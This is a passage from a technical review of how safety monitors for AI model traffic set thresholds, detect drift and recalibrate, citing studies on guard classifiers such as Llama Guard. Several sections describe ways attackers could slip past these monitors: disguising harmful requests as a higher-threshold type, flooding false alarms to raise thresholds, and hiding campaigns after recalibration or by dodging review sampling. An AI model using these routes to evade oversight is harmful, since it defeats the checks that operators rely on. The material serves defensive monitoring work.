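| Thresholds | FPR, routine | FPR, infrastructure | Harmful routine caught | Harmful infrastructure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for both | 1% | 12% | 88% | 88% |
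| 2.33 for routine, 3.48 for infrastructure | 1% | 1% | 88% | 51% |
| 3.48 for both | 0.03% | 1% | 51% | 51% |

Separate thresholds give both types the same FPR, but the monitor now misses half of the attacks on infrastructure. They also give attackers a reason to disguise any harmful request as an infrastructure question, where the threshold is higher. Using the higher threshold for everything removes that incentive and makes the FPR limit independent of the router, but it also lowers detection for routine requests. An operator may reasonably accept a higher FPR for infrastructure and have people review the extra alarms.

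Schirmer and colleagues show how to limit the miss rate instead. They apply the same rule to labelled harmful sequences and choose the smallest λ that keeps misses within the limit. When the permitted miss rate was low, the false-alarm rate was high. With one threshold, an operator can fix either rate in advance, but the other then depends on the quality of the scores.

The minimum sample sizes are the same, but they now apply to harmful cases. A 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 labelled harmful cases of each type, and a 1% limit requires 99. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 99,000 cases to include 99 harmful ones, and more to include 99 of each type. Exchangeability is also less plausible for attacks than for benign traffic, because attackers who adapt may send requests that score lower than the ones the operator labelled.

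## Drift alarms and recalibration for deployed safety classifiers

A conformal threshold keeps its guarantee only while new benign cases resemble the ones used to set it. Operators could use labelled cases to check whether they still do, but labelled cases are scarce and arrive late. Operators can instead run a drift detector, which needs no labels. It compares the monitor's recent scores with older ones and raises a drift alarm if they differ too much. The operator then investigates or recalibrates.

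Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such a detector on four classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt is unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are guard models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, respectively.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

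The detector stores an early batch of scores as a reference. After each new case, it compares the reference with the latest w scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. D is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

Random variation keeps D above 0 even without drift, and recalculating D after every case gives it many chances to trigger a false alarm. Leong therefore ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those values. That level is imprecise because it depends almost entirely on the two highest values.

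If m of the w scores in the window come from new cases, and the new scores differ from the reference by D₀, then the difference D between the window and the reference is roughly (m/w) × D₀. With a window of 100 and an alarm level of 0.3, the detector needs about 30 new cases to trigger an alarm, even if old and new scores don't overlap at all. If new cases make up only a share c of the traffic, D levels off at about c × D₀, so a small but lasting change may never trigger an alarm.

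Leong's results for DeBERTa fit this approximation. With 100 reference scores, the detector raised an alarm in 4 of 10 streams when 30% of the traffic was new. Using 500 reference scores lowered the alarm level from 0.29 to 0.19, and the detector then caught all 10. For fainter changes, Leong simulated a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up small deviations over many cases. It could detect a change affecting 4% of traffic, but needed about 930 cases.

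In the main benchmark, each run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, versions in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), long multi-turn texts, public jailbreaks, or requests with an optimised attack string at the end. There were 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds.

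Leong counted a run as a success if the alarm came after the shift began and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. By this measure, 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%) succeeded. The detector eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so all 106 failures were false alarms. The average delay was 39.7 cases with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. Paraphrases took 28 cases to detect with DeBERTa and 70 with Llama Guard, but attack strings took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard. An operator therefore can't infer the delay for one kind of shift from the delay for another. False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-case streams without a shift. Even at 2%, a service with 100,000 prompts a day would get about four false alarms a day.

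### A changed mix or lost accuracy

These results don't show that the detector can identify a failing classifier. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would also have triggered an alarm. Leong therefore describes the benchmark as a test for changes in scores, not for lost accuracy. In 200 of the 300 long texts, the software cut off the harmful passage before the text reached the classifiers, and the harmless text that remained still triggered alarms.

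In a separate experiment, Leong tested the detector on varied but harmless traffic, combining prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and scoring them with DeBERTa. The detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Using the varied traffic to set the alarm threshold reduced the rate to 2.6%, but a higher threshold also makes real shifts harder to detect. Leong had already removed prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so an operator's harmless traffic could be even more varied. CUSUM's false alarm rate on the varied traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, so its reliability is still unclear.

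A detector that pools all cases reacts to a change of mix, just as a pooled alarm rate does. If one type's share moves from α to β and the rest belongs to a second type, then

D = |β − α| × D₁₂,

where D₁₂ is the difference between the two types' scores. Nothing about the monitor's accuracy on either type has to change.

In the earlier example, benign infrastructure requests score 1.15 standard deviations higher than routine ones, so D₁₂ is 0.43. The table compares two changes. In the first, infrastructure grows from 10% to 50% of benign traffic. In the second, all infrastructure scores fall by one standard deviation, so a threshold of 2.33 catches 57% of infrastructure attacks instead of 88%. Each detector uses a window of 1,000 cases and an alarm level of 0.10.

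| Value of D, apart from chance | All cases | True infrastructure cases | Cases the 90% router labels "infrastructure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure grows from 10% to 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Infrastructure scores fall | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The pooled detector raises an alarm for the harmless change and misses the harmful one. A detector for true infrastructure cases raises an alarm only for the harmful change. A detector for cases the router labels as infrastructure raises an alarm for both, because the growth of infrastructure also changes which cases get that label. If the router's accuracy is stable, the share of cases with that label again distinguishes the two changes.

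Monitoring by group takes longer. The detector for true infrastructure cases needs about 260 of them to reach the alarm level, so it has to wait for 2,600 cases of all types. A window of 100 would respond sooner to a large change, but its alarm level would have to be about 0.32 to allow for chance, so it would miss smaller changes. Monitoring more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent detectors has a 2% chance of a false alarm over some period, the chance of at least one is 33%.

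*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows that a fixed alarm level can cause frequent false alarms when samples are small. Singh took daily batches from unchanged census data and checked them with the population stability index, which compares the shares of cases in ten bins. At the usual alarm level, batches of 50 triggered false alarms on all 30 days, and batches of 200 did so on an average of 1.6 days.

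Medical researchers monitor patient groups for similar reasons. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that a model can get worse for one group while its overall performance looks stable. In *KAISEN* (2026), a monitor for clinical models caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients, but it also raised 27 false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold reduced false alarms but lengthened delays. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes testing directly whether performance has dropped unacceptably for any sufficiently large group, which requires cases with known outcomes.

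### Sorting by the monitor's own verdict

An operator can avoid router errors by sorting cases according to the classifier's verdict, which is always available. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train one probe for cases that a classifier calls safe and another for cases it calls unsafe. Each probe uses the classifier's activations to estimate the probability that the verdict violates the operator's policy. If that probability is above one half, the system reverses the verdict.

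Using two probes instead of one shared probe raised agreement with the policy by 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. Also giving each verdict its own score adjustment changed agreement by less than 0.03 points, so nearly all the benefit of sorting in this case came from the separate probes.

The same estimates feed separate CUSUM tests for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, each of which raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts of its type become more common. A rise in doubtful "safe" verdicts suggests missed harm, and a rise in doubtful "unsafe" verdicts suggests needless blocking. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on traffic screened by Llama Guard 3, gradually adding prompts from a category the probes had not been trained on. They compared it with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector on the pooled scores.

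Both monitors detected the new category in all 100 runs. The split monitor detected it when it made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, compared with 13.4% for the pooled monitor. But the split monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without drift, while the pooled monitor raised none. The split monitor's advantage was that it identified the kind of error. In the runs with the new category, every first alarm came from the "safe" verdicts. When the researchers instead added harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked, every first alarm came from the "unsafe" verdicts.

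After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu label fresh cases, drawn in the same mix as when the alarm went off, and refit the probes. They accept the new probes if neither the share of harm caught nor the rate of needless blocking is more than five points worse than before the drift. The new probes passed this test in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels. But the share of harm caught rose in only 44 of those 79, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Many alarms therefore seem to have gone off while the old probes still worked about as well as the new ones. The acceptance test is also imprecise, since the measured share of harm caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 points.

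Recalibration can also hide later attacks. After each successful repair, the researchers added the new category to the reference traffic and started another campaign. Two of five such sequences ended with a campaign that triggered no alarm, because the reference already contained the earlier attacks. Without an alarm, nobody labels cases, so nobody learns whether the campaign did harm. The same could happen to an operator who follows Leong's advice and sets the alarm level on production traffic, if that traffic contains unnoticed attacks.

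### When weighted recalibration fails silently

Leong also tried to make the classifiers reliable again after a drift alarm, without using new labels. The method gives each prompt a prediction set, which can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and should contain the true label 90% of the time. The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

After an alarm, the method weights old labelled cases by the density ratio and recalculates the threshold for including a label. It estimates this ratio as in propensity scoring, using a logistic regression that distinguishes old cases from new ones by their embeddings, which are lists of 768 to 4,096 activations from the classifier. Leong limits each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

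For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly. It gave every old case almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the floor of 0.1. Equal weights leave the old cases in their original proportions, so the method no longer adapted to the new traffic, but it still produced a threshold as usual. A common check is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

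which falls when a few cases carry most of the weight. Here it reached its maximum of 300 for 300 cases, which an operator could easily mistake for a good sign.

The table shows how often the prediction sets contained the true label. Before the shift, the figures were between 88% and 91.5%.

| Sets with the true label (%) | Paraphrases, unweighted | Paraphrases, weighted | Jailbreaks, unweighted | Jailbreaks, weighted | Jailbreaks, weighted in 32 dimensions |
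|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39.5 | 78.5 | 82.5 | 98.5 | – |
| Text-Moderation | 36.5 | 37.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 88.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 19.0 | 19.5 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 89.5 |

Even the small gains for the three failed cases are partly an artefact of the formula, which gives the new case a fixed weight of 1. That weight counts for more when every old case has a weight of 0.1, and this raises the threshold slightly.

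With more dimensions than cases, a regression can find differences between groups that don't really differ. Leong showed this by randomly labeling unchanged prompts "old" or "new" and fitting a regression to their Text-Moderation embeddings. The regression classified 94% of its training cases correctly but did no better than chance on other cases, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, since DeBERTa's embeddings are the same size and did not have this problem.

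Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made perfect separation impossible and produced the gains in the last column. The remedy depends on the number of dimensions, since ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 and both guard models' weights did at 128. Leong measured the recovery only for jailbreaks.

These gains also don't show that the classifiers became more accurate. All the old labelled cases were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, and weighting by features can't correct for that change in labels. A prediction set that contains both labels is always right, but it amounts to abstaining. Leong did not measure how many sets contained both, so the method may have reached 90% by abstaining on many more prompts.

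### Empty prediction sets as a warning

Empty prediction sets, those that contain no label, can also reveal a shift. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, fine-tuned six language models to classify network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. Li calibrated each model on one dataset and tested it on another, then repeated the test with the datasets swapped. In each of the 12 tests, none of the 2,000 prediction sets contained the true label, and 96% to 100% of the sets were empty.

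The sets were empty because the models had been extremely confident on familiar traffic, which made the calibrated threshold for including a label very high. For one model, a label needed a probability of at least 98.8%, but on the new traffic this model never gave a true label more than 86.6%.

This warning needs no labels. An empty set always misses the true label, so without a shift, empty sets can't occur more often than the permitted error rate, which here was at most 10%. But empty sets don't show whether the model is wrong. Nearly all of one model's sets were empty in both directions, yet it was right on 78% of the new traffic in one direction and 0.6% in the other. Empty sets also give no warning of confident mistakes. The detector of planted instructions that gave almost every attack a probability near zero would have put "safe" in the set for nearly every attack.

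### Updating thresholds from feedback

If reviewers report which cases were benign, the operator can adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès introduced a simple way to do this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. Applied to a monitor's FPR, it changes the threshold t after each benign case:

after a false alarm: t ← t + η(1 − α)

after a correct pass: t ← t − ηα,

where α is the target FPR and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 1% and η = 0.01, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and a correct pass lowers it by 0.0001. The two balance when one benign case in 100 raises an alarm.

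Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, extend the method to overlapping groups, where the threshold is again a sum of amounts, one for each group the case belongs to. After each benign case, the method applies the update to all of that case's groups. Adding up the updates for a group with n benign cases gives

FPR − α = (change in the group's amount) / (ηn).

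If the amount has risen by 0.2 and η is 0.01, the FPR is 0.2 percentage points above target for a group with 10,000 benign cases and 10 points above target for a group with 200. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that the amounts grow at most in proportion to the square root of the total number of cases. In experiments, the amounts stayed well below this bound.

This result needs no exchangeability, so it holds however the traffic changes. But it limits only the average FPR over time. The FPR could be far too high one month and far too low the next and still average 1%. The result also applies to the groups as the router assigned them. An attacker could also raise the threshold by sending many harmless requests that look dangerous. At the step size above, 50 false alarms in a row raise it by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would let many real attacks through.

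### Late labels and unreviewed cases

The update assumes that the true label arrives before the next case. If labels arrive late, the monitor scores many cases before a correction takes effect, and the threshold can overshoot, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains. Suppose the FPR has risen to 5% and the labels for 1,000 benign cases arrive together. The 50 false alarms and 950 correct passes raise the threshold by 0.4, even if 0.05 would have been enough.

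That paper limits the effect by averaging the updates for labels that arrive together. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes running several copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each receives its label before its next turn, but each copy then learns from only a fraction of the cases. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a guarantee for labels up to D rounds late, with error terms D times as large.

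Missing labels are a greater problem because reviewers mostly examine cases that were already flagged. Every benign case among those is a false alarm, so an update that uses only reviewed cases can raise the threshold but never lower it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most online conformal methods assume full labels, and that earlier methods for partial labels assumed that cases are independent and come from an unchanging source.

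Posts on the social network Bluesky show how unrepresentative reviewed cases can be. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that researchers judged 83.7% of moderated posts unsafe, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen ones. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found 27 harmful posts in a random sample, of which Bluesky had labelled only 6, all with automated tools. The sample is small, but an operator who looked only at moderated posts would have missed the other 21.

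*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a way to set the threshold for a system that detects unfamiliar inputs. Its "false positives" are unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts as normal, so they correspond to a safety monitor's misses. People label every flagged case and a random sample of passed cases, each selected with a small probability p. Each sampled case counts 1/p times, which makes the estimated number of misses correct on average. The method chooses a threshold that keeps an upper limit on the miss rate below the target.

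Estimates of a monitor's miss rate from sampled labels can be very noisy when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 150 of 200 harmful cases in a day's traffic of 100,000, so its true miss rate is 25%. If reviewers label 1% of the cases that pass, they have a 61% chance of finding none of the 50 misses (0.99⁵⁰), and would then estimate a miss rate of zero. If they find one, it counts as 100 because they labelled one case in 100, and their estimate is 100 / 250 = 40%. Labelling 10% of passed cases would find about five misses but require nearly 10,000 labels a day.

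Pooling labels over weeks reduces noise only if the traffic stays the same. *ASAT* (2025), which extends this approach by also updating the scores, assumes accurate labels and an unchanging source of cases. It suggests restarting after a detected change, which would discard the labels collected so far.

Operators who need miss rates by group can review rare types at a higher rate, as long as they weight each case by the inverse of its sampling probability. But this sampling also relies on the router's labels. If reviewers check 10% of passed cases labelled "infrastructure" and 1% of those labelled "routine", an infrastructure attack disguised as routine maintenance has only a 1% chance of review.
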